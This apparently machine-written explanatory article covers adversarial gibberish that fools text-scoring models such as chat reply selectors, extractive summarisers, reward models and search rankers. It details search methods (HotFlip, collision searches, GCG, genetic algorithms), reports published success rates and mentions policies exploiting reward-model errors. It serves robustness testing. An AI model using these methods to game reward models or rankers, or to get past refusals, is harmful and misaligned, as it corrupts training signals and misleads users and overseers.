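# Adversarial text against the models that rank chat replies and summaries, and when a fooled score changes the output

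## How a score picks a chat reply or a summary

Many language systems choose a text by ranking. The system gathers several texts, called the candidate pool, and a scoring model gives each one a number. The text with the highest number goes to the user or becomes a training example for another model. Email programs pick suggested replies this way, and some news summarisers pick sentences this way. Developers of chat assistants can use ranking both when the assistant answers and when they train it.

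Choosing a text by its score assumes that better texts get higher scores, and this assumption can fail badly. Researchers have built strings of obviously meaningless words (gibberish, from here on) that a scoring model still ranks above a sensible reply, or above the best sentence in an article. Such failures have mostly been studied separately for each application. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) argue for studying search rankers and the scorers behind chat assistants as one class, because both give a text a single number and both fail in a way that can be checked, by scoring a worse text above a better one.

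### From words to a number

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers also called a vector. In the base version of BERT, a pretrained language model that many scorers of the late 2010s built on, each vector has 768 numbers. The layers of the network recompute each token's vector from the vectors around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The network then reduces the whole sequence to one vector, often the output at a special marker token. An enormous number of token strings map into this 768-number space, and nothing in the arithmetic keeps the vectors of nonsensical strings away from those of sensible ones.

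A system can score a reply to a message by encoding each text separately and comparing the results, or by reading both together. *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods. A Bi-encoder turns the message into one vector and the reply into another, then scores the pair by their dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. For example, (2, 1) and (3, −1) score 6 − 1 = 5. Because the reply's vector does not depend on the message, the system can compute it once and store it, which makes it possible to search millions of replies quickly. A Cross-encoder joins the message and reply into one sequence, runs the network over all of it, and converts the resulting vector into a score. This lets every word of the reply interact with every word of the message, but the network must run in full for each candidate. On a dialogue test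 with 20 choices per turn, the Cross-encoder picked the right reply 84.8% of the time and the Bi-encoder 81.7%. The Poly-encoder is a compromise that uses several vectors for the message and one stored vector for each reply.

### Four systems that act on a score

The reply selector is the simplest case. Google's Smart Reply suggested short email replies that the user could send with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reported that it assisted with 10% of mobile replies in the Inbox app. A neural network estimated how probable each reply in a fixed set was as an answer to the incoming message, and the system looked for the most probable ones. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a version that narrows roughly the 100 best-scoring replies to about three suggestions. Research tests use smaller pools. In Persona-Chat, a collection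 of conversations between people who each play a character, the scorer has to pick the real next line from 20 candidates, 19 of which are random lines from elsewhere in the collection. Humeau and colleagues point out that a finished system would search the entire training set of over 100,000 lines.

An extractive summariser copies sentences out of the document, so the candidates are the document's own sentences. Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, put a marker token before every sentence, run BERT over the article, and use the output at each marker as the vector for its sentence. A few further layers let the sentence vectors influence one another, and a final step converts each vector to a score between 0 and 1. The three highest-scoring sentences become the summary. CNN articles in their data average 34 sentences, and the program cuts each article off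 after 512 tokens, so sentences near the end of a long article are never scored.

In best-of-n selection, a language model, called the policy, writes n new answers to one prompt. A reward model scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The reward model has learned from human or AI preferences to give a prompt x and a response y a single score, written r(x, y). The method needs no further training of the policy and works with almost any model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list among its advantages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also warn that a larger n makes it easier to hit on an output that exploits the reward model's errors.

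The same reward model can instead train the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They collected people's choices between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to the choices, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy's weights so that its summaries scored higher. The policy did not train on the raw score, however. Its reward for summary y of post x was

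R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The further training raises a text's probability above its old value, the more the penalty takes away. One stated purpose is to keep the summaries close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, a precaution that makes sense only if scores on other kinds of text are unreliable.

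The reply selector and the summariser described here date from 2016 to 2019. Developers still train language models on human preferences, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this as one of several stages in finishing a model. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can train on the result of that check instead of using a reward model.

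### What a preference comparison pins down

A reward model usually starts life as a language model. Developers take off the layer that predicts the next token and put in a small one that converts the vector at the last token into a single number. The training data are comparisons: an annotator gets one prompt and two responses and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, links such choices to scores. The probability that the chosen response y_c beats the rejected response y_r is σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

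loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose an annotator prefers summary A to summary B, and the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 to A being preferred, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training pushes A's score up relative to B's in proportion to 1 − σ, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so a pair already in the right order has less influence on training.

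Adding 100 to both scores gives 102.0 and 100.5, which leaves the difference at 1.5 and the loss at 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. A raw score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "good". Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, but that is a convention. A report that some gibberish "scored 7" means very little unless it names the text that the gibberish beat on the same prompt.

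Adding 100 to every score leaves gibberish as far behind as before, so this freedom to shift does not by itself put gibberish ahead. Gibberish could score higher than a real summary because the training pairs leave it out. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, explains that a learned difference in score is meaningful only between texts that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compared only poems with poems and code with code, the data would give no basis for ranking a poem against a program. The same is true of gibberish, because Stiennon and colleagues drew their pairs from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written summaries and various baselines, all of them attempts at a summary. If a meaningless string g is a third response to the post above, no term in the loss contains r(x, g), so the reward model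 could score g at −5 or +9 and the loss on A and B would stay at 0.20.

That is the first reason why scores on strange text are unconstrained, but they are not random. One network computes all the scores, and *ResponseRank* notes that the network's smoothness carries learned differences over to similar texts. A reward model may well give most gibberish a poor score. But no particular string is guaranteed one, and someone looking for an exception needs only one of the more than 10^89 sequences of 20 tokens that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows.

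The older systems have the same gap. When Humeau and colleagues trained their reply scorers, the wrong answers were real replies to other messages, up to 511 for each right one. This teaches a scorer to tell a fitting reply from an unfitting one, but not from text that is not a reply at all. Liu and Lapata's summariser does learn an absolute scale, because every training sentence is labelled 1 or 0, but all of those sentences came from news articles.

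### Unrelated text, same verdict

Much of the research on fooling language models concerns adversarial examples, in which a small change to a text keeps its meaning but changes the model's output. Putting dots between the letters of an insult, for instance, can get it past a filter for toxic comments. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) studies the reverse problem. A semantic collision is a text unrelated to the input that the scoring model still rates as similar or relevant to it.

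In one dialogue used by Song and colleagues, a speaker went to school to be a vet and didn't like it, and the top-ranked reply was "buy vlagra in canadian pharmacy to breath as four ranger color". For an article about how little Britons sleep, the summariser's first choice was a string that begins "iec cu franks believe carbon chat fix pay". The researchers found these strings by a computer search with full access to the models' weights. They also steered the search towards more natural-looking sentences, which are off the subject but not gibberish.

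A common check for adversarial examples is to make small edits to a text and see whether its score stays about the same. A scorer can pass that check and still rank a collision first, because a collision need not resemble any legitimate text.

### A higher score and a different output

Whether adversarial text fools the score and whether it changes the output are separate questions. Score success means that the adversarial text scores higher than a stated comparison text. Output change means that the system returns, or learns to write, a text it would not have returned or written without the fooled score.

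Tamber and colleagues measured score success and changes in output with different experiments. To test reward models for score success, they edited responses that annotators had rejected and counted a success when the edited version outscored the chosen response. When they inserted sentences into a good response, they used a looser standard and counted any increase over its original score. Neither experiment returned a text to a user or trained a model, so to learn about outputs they had to train policies on the reward models and compare what the policies wrote.

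Gibberish can outscore a good reply without changing the output. Suppose a good reply scores 4.0 and a piece of gibberish scores 5.1, which counts as score success. If the pool also holds another sensible reply that scores 6.0, a system that returns one text returns that reply. In a summariser that prints three sentences, however, gibberish ranked third appears in the summary without having outscored the best sentence.

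How a score affects the output depends on who can add text to the candidate pool, what else is in the pool, and what the system does with the highest-scoring candidate.

The four systems differ widely in who can add candidates to the pool. Kannan and colleagues built Smart Reply's pool in advance from the most frequent anonymised sentences in users' email, and filtered it for quality. An outsider has almost no way to add a high-scoring string except by making it one of the most common sentences in the mail. A summariser has no such barrier, so anyone who writes the article or can insert a sentence into it can add to the pool. In best-of-n selection, only the policy adds candidates, so a string the policy would almost never write will almost never be chosen, however high its score. Training on a reward model also keeps outsiders from adding candidates, but Tamber and colleagues treat the policy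 itself as the adversary, because each update moves it towards whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues observe that the policy can end up writing responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. The comparisons in that data did little to determine how such responses should score.

To be chosen, a string must outscore every other candidate in the pool. A string that ranks first in Persona-Chat has beaten one real answer and 19 random lines. In a pool of 100,000 lines, some will probably suit the conversation about as well as the real answer, and the best of them may score higher than it does. A best-of-n pool is usually far smaller, but every candidate in it was generated in response to the prompt.

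The systems also differ in what they do with the top-scoring text. Smart Reply drops redundant suggestions, offers a negative answer if the other two are affirmative, and leaves the sending to a person, who would presumably not choose nonsense. Liu and Lapata's program skips any sentence that shares three consecutive words with one already in the summary. This prevents repetition but doesn't stop gibberish, which is unlikely to repeat anything in the article. Best-of-n selection sends the top-scoring response directly to the user. Training uses the score, along with those of many other responses, to update the model rather than to pick a response to show. Whether later text changes depends on how often the high-scoring string appears and how heavily the penalty weighs against it.

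## Searching for a meaningless text that scores well

A tester can find the highest-scoring one-token reply by trying every token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten reward models, scoring each token in vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 as a complete reply to the same prompt. Even the smaller vocabulary allows more than 16 billion two-token replies, so to find longer gibberish, a tester has to start from some text, change it, and keep the changes that raise the score. The published methods differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try.

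### Estimating what a swap will gain

Take a text of 15 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000. Trying every replacement at every position would mean running the scoring model 450,000 times to make one swap. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced nearly all of those runs with an estimate. Their search runs the model forwards once to get the score and backwards once to get the gradient. For every number in every token's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the score would rise if that number grew a little. The estimated gain from a swap is then

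gain ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇S

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, ∇S is the gradient of the score at that position, and the dot is the dot product. One backward pass covers every position, so after it the 450,000 estimates cost only some multiplication.

Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped single characters to raise a classifier's error, but the formula also works for words and for any score that has a gradient. Song and colleagues, who used HotFlip as their baseline, print the difference with the old embedding first. Maximising that would select the swaps estimated to be worst, so their formula needs the order reversed. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the order used here.

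Suppose, as an invented example, that each token's embedding is two numbers, (a, b). With the rest of the text fixed, the score depends on the token at one position as S = 4a − a² + b². The current token is "the", at (1, 0), so the score is 3. The gradient, (4 − 2a, 2b), is (2, 0) there.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated gain | New score | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
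| ledger | (5, 0) | 8 | −5 | −8 |
| violet | (1, 3) | 0 | 12 | 9 |

For "copper", the embedding changes by (1, 0), so the estimate is (1, 0) · (2, 0) = 2, which has the right sign but is too large. The estimate for "ledger" is badly wrong because the gradient is the slope at "the", and "ledger" is so far away that the score has passed its peak and fallen well below where it started.

The usual remedy is to run the model on the few replacements with the highest estimates. If the search checks the top two here, it rejects "ledger" and accepts "copper". It still misses "violet", by far the best of the three, because it never checks a replacement with an estimate of 0.

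Both errors occur in practice. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used the same estimate to search for texts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. It drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates. Within that group, the replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranks, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimate also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. *ADAPT* targeted internal features rather than a ranking score, but its results are a good reason to compute exact scores for dozens of candidates instead of two or three.

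HotFlip is simple and takes little compute, and every intermediate text is real text that the tester can read and score. But it changes one token at a time, so it can miss two swaps that only help together. Ebrahimi and colleagues partly addressed this with beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step instead of only the best one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reports that beam search helped little or not at all against classifiers but substantially against reading-comprehension systems.

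*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reward models to estimate how much each token in a response adds to the score, using one backward pass instead of one run per token. After a search, a tester could use this to check whether the whole string of gibberish contributes to the score or two tokens account for nearly all of it.

### Moving every word at once

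Song and colleagues' aggressive method gets round the one-token limit by letting each position hold a blend of words. At every position the search keeps one number z for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w/τ) / Σ_v exp(z_v/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. If the vocabulary had three words with z values of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 would give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which is closer to choosing a single word. The scoring model then receives the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the z values, so the search can compute the gradient of the score with respect to every z at every position. It then moves all the z values a small step in the direction that raises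 the score, and repeats. Song and colleagues took 30 steps.

The result is a high-scoring series of blends, which can't be typed as text. The method turns them into words with a left-to-right beam search, because picking the most probable word at each position ignores how the words work together and gives poor results. For a reply, the search tries the 30 most probable words in first position, each followed by the blends for the remaining positions, and keeps the five that score best. It then tries 30 second words after each of those five, and so on to the end. A 15-word reply takes at most 5 × 30 × 15 = 2,250 runs of the scoring model.

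If the score can still improve, the search turns the words back into blends and starts another round of climbing. Each chosen word gets a probability of 0.9, and the other words share the remaining 0.1. If the other words had zero probability, their z values would be minus infinity, and no number of small steps could bring them back.

Song and colleagues' searches took 10 to 60 seconds per text on one graphics card from 2018. Their aggressive method reached higher average scores than their HotFlip baseline on every task they tried. It does not favour readable text, and its output is gibberish.

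### Adding a language model to the search

Gibberish has an obvious giveaway, which is that a language model finds it improbable. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(w_t | w_1 … w_(t−1)))

Here T is the number of words and P is the probability a language model assigns to each word given the words before it. If a two-word text gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10, the same as if each word were one of ten equally likely choices. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and a list of unrelated words has very high perplexity, so a system could screen out aggressive collisions by rejecting text above a perplexity threshold.

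Song and colleagues designed two further methods to get past such a screen. Both look for a text c that does well on a joint objective:

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

The search ranks each candidate text c by (1 − β)S(x, c) + β log P(c), where S(x, c) is the score of c for the input x, P(c) is the probability of the whole text under the language model, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fluency counts. Suppose text A scores 9 with a log-probability of −60, and text B scores 7 with a log-probability of −30. With β at 0.05, A ranks higher, 5.55 to 5.15. With β at 0.1, B ranks higher, 3.3 to 2.1.

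The right β depends on the scale of the scores, so a tester who copies a β from one scoring model to another changes the balance without meaning to. In Song and colleagues' tests, the correct reply averaged about 17 with one reply scorer, while the summariser's scores never exceed 1. For their more fluent method, they set β at 0.15 for replies and 0.02 for summaries.

The regularised aggressive method keeps the blends and the climbing and adds a language-model term. At each position it computes the cross-entropy between the blend and the language model's prediction for the next word, a number that is small when the two agree. A search for probable text has to subtract this number. (The published pseudo-code adds it, which looks like another slip of sign.)

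The method also exploits the low perplexity that language models assign to common words repeated over and over. Song and colleagues restricted part of the text, for instance the second half, to the most frequent English words. Because perplexity averages over the whole text, these words can lower it greatly. Fifteen rare words with a probability of 0.00001 each have a perplexity of 100,000. Adding fifteen very predictable words with a probability of 0.3 each lowers the perplexity of the whole to about 580, although the first fifteen words are as meaningless as before. Despite its low perplexity, the text looks even worse to a human reader than an aggressive collision.

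The natural method instead writes the text with a language model from the start. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The search adjusts these probabilities with a few gradient steps towards words that raise the score, then shortlists the most probable words, 128 of them for replies. It runs the scoring model on the text so far plus each shortlisted word, ranks the results by the joint objective, and keeps the best ten. The shortlist saves a lot of computation because the language model covers every possible next word in one run, while the scoring model needs a separate run for each.

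Song and colleagues set β to 0 for this method on one of their tasks, detecting duplicate questions. The language model then influenced the text only through the shortlist it produced.

The natural method needs a language model that shares the scoring model's vocabulary. Song and colleagues trained one where none was available. This requirement should be easier to meet for reward models, since the language model each was built from is often still available. Many of the natural method's texts are not gibberish, so a tester should report them separately.

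### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, returns to swapping real tokens. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find strings that get a chat model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) traces it to HotFlip by way of AutoPrompt (2020). HotFlip picks the one replacement with the best estimate, AutoPrompt keeps the best k as candidates, and GCG adds randomness.

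Each round of GCG starts with a backward pass that ranks the possible replacement tokens at every position, and the search keeps the best k for each position. It then makes a batch of copies of the current text, replacing one token in each copy, at a random position, with a random choice from that position's k candidates. Finally, it runs the model on the whole batch and carries the best text into the next round. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of how language models respond to gibberish, used 20-token strings, 256 candidates per position, batches of 256 and 1,000 rounds, which amounts to 256,000 exact evaluations for one string.

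The random draw makes sense because the estimate is unreliable. Cardoso and colleagues found that a replacement ranked 200th may be almost as likely to help as the one ranked first, and the draw gives both the same chance of a proper test.

GCG can raise any score that has a gradient. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran it for 3,000 steps to make a prompt's vector match an image's. Christian and colleagues adapted it to reward models to search for the responses with the highest and lowest rewards. They had to modify it for strings of two to five tokens because the original algorithm tends to loop.

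The result of a search also depends partly on luck. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the strongest activation found in ordinary text. Starting from text written by a language model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Melamed and colleagues, who were looking for garbled prompts with the same effect as readable ones, did better from a sensible first guess than from arbitrary tokens on about 90 of 100 prompts. But a sensible first guess may leave sensible words in the result, so a tester looking for unrelated gibberish is safer using several different meaningless starts.

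GCG works on tokens, but software may split the finished string into different tokens when it processes the text again, which changes the score. The score to report is the one for the plain text.

### Searching with scores alone

Every method so far needs the scoring model's weights to compute a gradient, but a genetic algorithm needs only the model's scores. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used one to fool a model that classified film reviews. They began with 60 copies of a review, each with a small change, and measured how close each came to getting the wrong label. The best copy went straight into the next generation. The program filled the other places with children of paired copies, choosing high-scoring copies more often as parents. It took each word of a child at random from either parent, then changed one word. It repeated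 this process for up to 20 generations.

Alzantot and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms because they wanted each review to keep its meaning. A search for gibberish can drop that rule. In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) evolved strings of punctuation and symbols against an automatic metric for summaries, using the metric's score to select which strings to keep. They maintained a population of 10 strings for up to 2,000 generations, and a run took less than two hours on a machine with two virtual processors and no graphics card. The small set of symbols probably helped, because the search had no gradient to guide it and a random change drawn from 30,000 words is much less likely to improve the score.

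An attacker can approximate the gradient by making small changes and watching the score, but this may not be worth the trouble. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that approximate gradients helped slightly when the search could change words freely and not at all under tight constraints. In the free setting, simple heuristics succeeded nearly every time with about a tenth of the queries. The researchers concluded that their benchmark tasks were too easy, so the finding may not carry over to gibberish that has to win a ranking. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) instead uses the scores to train a language model, by reinforcement learning, to produce the strings.

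A finished product may show only its winning suggestion, without scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a genetic search that attacks classifiers that return only a label. The search first replaces words at random until the label changes. Against a reply selector, this step would have to find, by chance, gibberish that already ranks first. Developers testing their own product can avoid this problem by logging the scores.

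### Setting up a test

If a tester has the model's weights, it is worth using them to guide the search. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose character changes, succeeded more often than a search that made random changes and checked the result. Random changes are still a useful control in any test because comparing against them shows how much the gradient contributed.

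A tester who doesn't have the model's weights can search on a similar model and try the results on the real one. Song and colleagues built aggressive collisions for one reply scorer, and 77% of them also ranked first with another scorer built on the same pretrained model. But none of the collisions they built for a paraphrase detector based on BERT worked on one based on RoBERTa, a different pretrained model. So if texts found on a similar model fail on the real one, that is only weak evidence that the real model is safe.

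The tester also has to fix the length in advance, because HotFlip-style swaps and GCG never add or remove a token. A longer text gives the search more tokens to change. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), on automatic essay scoring, notes that longer insertions are more effective but shorter ones are harder to spot. Song and colleagues used 15 words for aggressive replies and 25 for regularised ones, which need room for the filler. Results at different lengths are hard to compare unless the test report gives the lengths.

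A fluency constraint makes the search harder. Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG at four strengths, and stronger penalties gave weaker results. Melamed and colleagues also got worse matches with a fluency constraint. A tester who only wants to know whether gibberish can win should leave the constraint out, but should include it when testing a system that screens its candidates for perplexity.

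The search budget matters most when the search finds nothing. Even 256,000 evaluations cover a tiny fraction of the possible 20-token strings, and a run may fail because of an unlucky start. A negative result should be reported with the number of starts, the number of evaluations and the best score reached. It is much more convincing if the same search, with the same budget, succeeds against a model already known to be vulnerable.

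The last choice is how to keep the text unrelated to the input. An unconstrained search often finds relevant words, so the high score is partly deserved. When Christian and colleagues used GCG to find the best-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?", the top strings were ungrammatical but full of relevant words, including "Love".

Song and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking the vocabulary before the search. They banned every word of the input except stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). They then scored each word in the vocabulary against the input and banned the 500 to 2,000 highest-scoring words. *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) takes a similar precaution with image generators, excluding a list of words tied to the target meaning. Such bans probably do little harm to the search. Melamed and colleagues removed about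 15,000 of 32,000 tokens from a GCG search for readability, and it did about as well.

The filter lets through some clearly relevant words. One of Song and colleagues' collisions for a question about cannabis oil contains "marijuana", and one for a question about losing weight contains "fitness". The ban on similar words relies on the scoring model's own ratings, so a word that any person would call relevant is allowed if the model rates it low by itself. The filter can also miss spelling variants. In the vocabularies that Christian and colleagues searched, "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens, so a ban has to list all of them.

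As a further check, Song and colleagues compared the finished texts with the inputs using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of word vectors. The collisions averaged below zero and the genuine answers above it. But the regularised reply collisions, the least readable, averaged −0.43 and the natural ones −0.10, so the score seems to drop for broken language as well as for a change of subject. Someone still has to read each winning string beside its input. If a related word got through, the tester can ban it and rerun the search.

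## Testing a chat reply selector and an extractive summariser

Song and colleagues tried their search methods on a chat reply selector and an extractive summariser. Both systems output whatever ranks highest, so a collision that ranks first changes the output as well as the score, at least within the test. The 2020 experiments used models that are now long out of date, but they still appear to be the fullest published test of gibberish against either kind of system.

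### How the tests worked

The chat test used the first 1,000 conversations in Persona-Chat's validation set, which was held back from training. Each conversation came with 20 candidate replies. Song and colleagues searched for a new text for each conversation and checked whether the selector ranked it first. They tested a Bi-encoder and a Poly-encoder with the developers' published weights.

For summaries, they attacked PreSumm, Liu and Lapata's summariser, using the first 1,000 articles in the validation set of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with short highlights. They added one made-up sentence to each article and ranked it against the article's own sentences.

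| Text | Bi-encoder: average score | Bi-encoder: ranked first | Poly-encoder: ranked first | PreSumm: average score | PreSumm: ranked first | PreSumm: in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reply or summary sentence | 17.14 | – | – | 0.51 | – | – |
| HotFlip | 21.20 | 78.5% | 73.1% | 0.50 | 67.9% | 96.5% |
| Aggressive | 23.79 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.69 | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Regularised aggressive | 21.66 | 92.9% | 90.7% | 0.58 | 90.7% | 100.0% |
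| Natural | 22.15 | 86.0% | 86.6% | 0.37 | 30.4% | 77.7% |

The aggressive method almost never failed. Its collisions missed first place in 2 of 1,000 conversations with the Bi-encoder and in 6 articles with the summariser, and those 6 still ranked second or third. According to the paper's introduction, the summariser chose the collisions 100% of the time, but the results table shows 100% only for a place in the top three and 99.4% for first place.

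PreSumm prints three sentences, so the last column comes closest to describing its output. The natural method's sentences made the top three in 77.7% of articles, and a reader of those summaries would probably have seen them, although they ranked first in only 30.4%.

Average scores are a poor guide to how often a collision ranks first. In chat, natural replies averaged higher than regularised ones (22.15 against 21.66) but came first less often. A few very high scores can raise an average, and a collision that scores just below the top reply still misses first place. In the summariser, HotFlip's sentences averaged slightly less than the true summary sentences but still ranked first in two-thirds of the articles. Each was ranked only against the sentences of its own article, and the model does not always give the true summary sentence the top score.

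The summariser test has no control with random gibberish, which would show how much the search added. If the summariser ranked sentences at random, a sentence added to an article of 34 would make the top three about 9% of the time, but the real rate for random words could be higher or lower. The paper also doesn't say where the extra sentence was inserted. News summarisers tend to favour opening sentences, so a string at the top of the article might be selected partly because of its position. Neither gap could plausibly explain a rate of 99.4%, but both matter more for the natural method's 30.4%.

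### What the winning texts looked like

In one conversation, a speaker mentions having children and dogs and asks how it is going. The top-ranked reply was an aggressive collision that began "is frantically in to it programs s junior falls" and had nothing to do with children, dogs or greetings. For an article about the singer Zayn Malik leaving the band One Direction, the aggressive search produced a sentence that began "bp interest yd £ offering funded fit literacy 2020".

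Song and colleagues print ranks but not scores for their chat and summary examples. With the Bi-encoder, aggressive replies scored 23.8 on average, compared with 17.1 for true replies. With the Poly-encoder, the averages were 31.9 and 25.3. The gap is about the same size for both models, although they score on different scales.

Some of the winners are more related to the conversation than they should be. For the would-be vet mentioned earlier, the regularised search found "kill veterans and oxygen snarled clearly you were", followed by a string of "a" and "to". The natural search found "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier but should". "Animal" is obviously related to vets. "Veterans" and "soldier" fit the other meaning of "vet", which suggests that the search matched the word regardless of which meaning the speaker intended. In another conversation, where someone had just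 eaten pizza, the aggressive collision starts "safer to eat that". The ban on words from the input excluded "ate" but not "eat".

A person would still call any of these replies nonsense. But the success rates include texts with a leaked word or two, and nobody checked by hand how many there were, so the rate for completely unrelated gibberish is unknown. It is probably still high with the aggressive method, since examples like the one about children and dogs succeeded without any obvious leaked words.

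True replies had an average BERTScore of 0.14 when compared with the conversation, and aggressive collisions averaged −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the summary test, true summaries averaged 0.38 and aggressive collisions −0.31. True replies score low because a good reply rarely repeats what the other person said, so a fitting reply scores only a little higher than an unrelated one.

### What an attacker would need

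In the tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and could add a text to the candidate pool. The tests ended at the ranking, and no person or filter checked the winning reply before it went out.

An attacker could realistically add a text to a summariser's input, but not to the fixed pool of a reply selector such as Smart Reply. So a 99.8% success rate in Persona-Chat describes the scoring model well, but it is weak evidence of how often a user of such a product would see gibberish.

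Access to the weights matters less if texts found on one model also work on another. The 77% transfer rate given earlier was for aggressive collisions moved from the Bi-encoder to the Poly-encoder. In the opposite direction, 71.3% still ranked first. The rates, in the same order, were 71.4% and 68.2% for natural collisions and 55.3% and 48.9% for HotFlip's. But both encoders started from the same pretrained model, so this is an easy case for transfer.

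Of the aggressive collisions built for a BERT paraphrase detector, 64.5% also fooled a second BERT detector trained with a different random seed, but none fooled the RoBERTa detector. An attacker who doesn't know which pretrained model a product uses might therefore fail. But Song and colleagues never tested a change of pretrained model with chat replies or summaries, so the result may not hold for those tasks. Paraphrase detection requires two texts to mean the same thing, which is a stricter test than whether a reply fits.

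### Reply selectors since 2020

Later research on reply selectors has mostly looked at wrong replies that read well. *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* (2020) describes an attack that needs no search and simply offers a random line copied from the conversation as a candidate for the next reply. On technical-support chats with ten candidates, selectors based on BERT and on ELECTRA, another pretrained model, did about equally well in the ordinary test, but the ELECTRA selectors did about 10 points better than the BERT selectors when the candidates included the copied line.

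In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) give a likely reason for such mistakes. Reply selectors tend to rely on how similar a reply's content is to the conversation, so they can wrongly choose replies that are on topic but don't answer anything. Lee and colleagues used a large language model to write such replies as wrong answers for training. This should help against a copied line, but it is less clear that it would help against gibberish, because the new wrong answers are still proper sentences.

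No one seems to have published a test of gibberish on a reply selector built from a current language model. The closest recent evidence comes from search rankers, which rank passages for a query much as a reply selector ranks replies for a conversation.

### Search rankers

Song and colleagues had also attacked a search ranker. When they added an aggressive collision to an irrelevant article ranked between 900th and 1,000th, the article moved into the top ten 49.9% of the time. Tamber and colleagues ran a tougher test in 2026. They took passages that people had marked as irrelevant to a query and edited each one until it ranked first or for up to 512 rounds, trying 256 versions in each round.

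One of their targets was a dense retriever, which turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and compares them, much like the chat Bi-encoder. The edited passage had to beat a collection of 8.8 million passages. Swaps guided by the gradient succeeded every time, after an average of 16 rounds, or about 4,000 versions of the passage. A larger pool contains stronger competitors, but this one didn't protect the retriever, which largely answers the worry that the 2020 test was too easy because Persona-Chat has only 20 candidates.

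The other target was a reranker, a model that reads the query and passage together and reorders a shortlist, here of 100 passages. Tamber and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model released in 2025. Gradient-guided swaps put the irrelevant passage first 97.9% of the time. Simple edits, such as inserting characters or duplicating words, succeeded 94.2% of the time, and swaps suggested by a language model that fills in blanks succeeded 93.8%. The last two methods need only the scores, so an attacker could use them without access to the model's weights, but would need a great many queries.

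These passages started as ordinary prose, so they were not necessarily gibberish. They may also have become relevant to the query, because the search procedure has no rule against adding words from it. Song and colleagues did use a filter, though it didn't catch everything.

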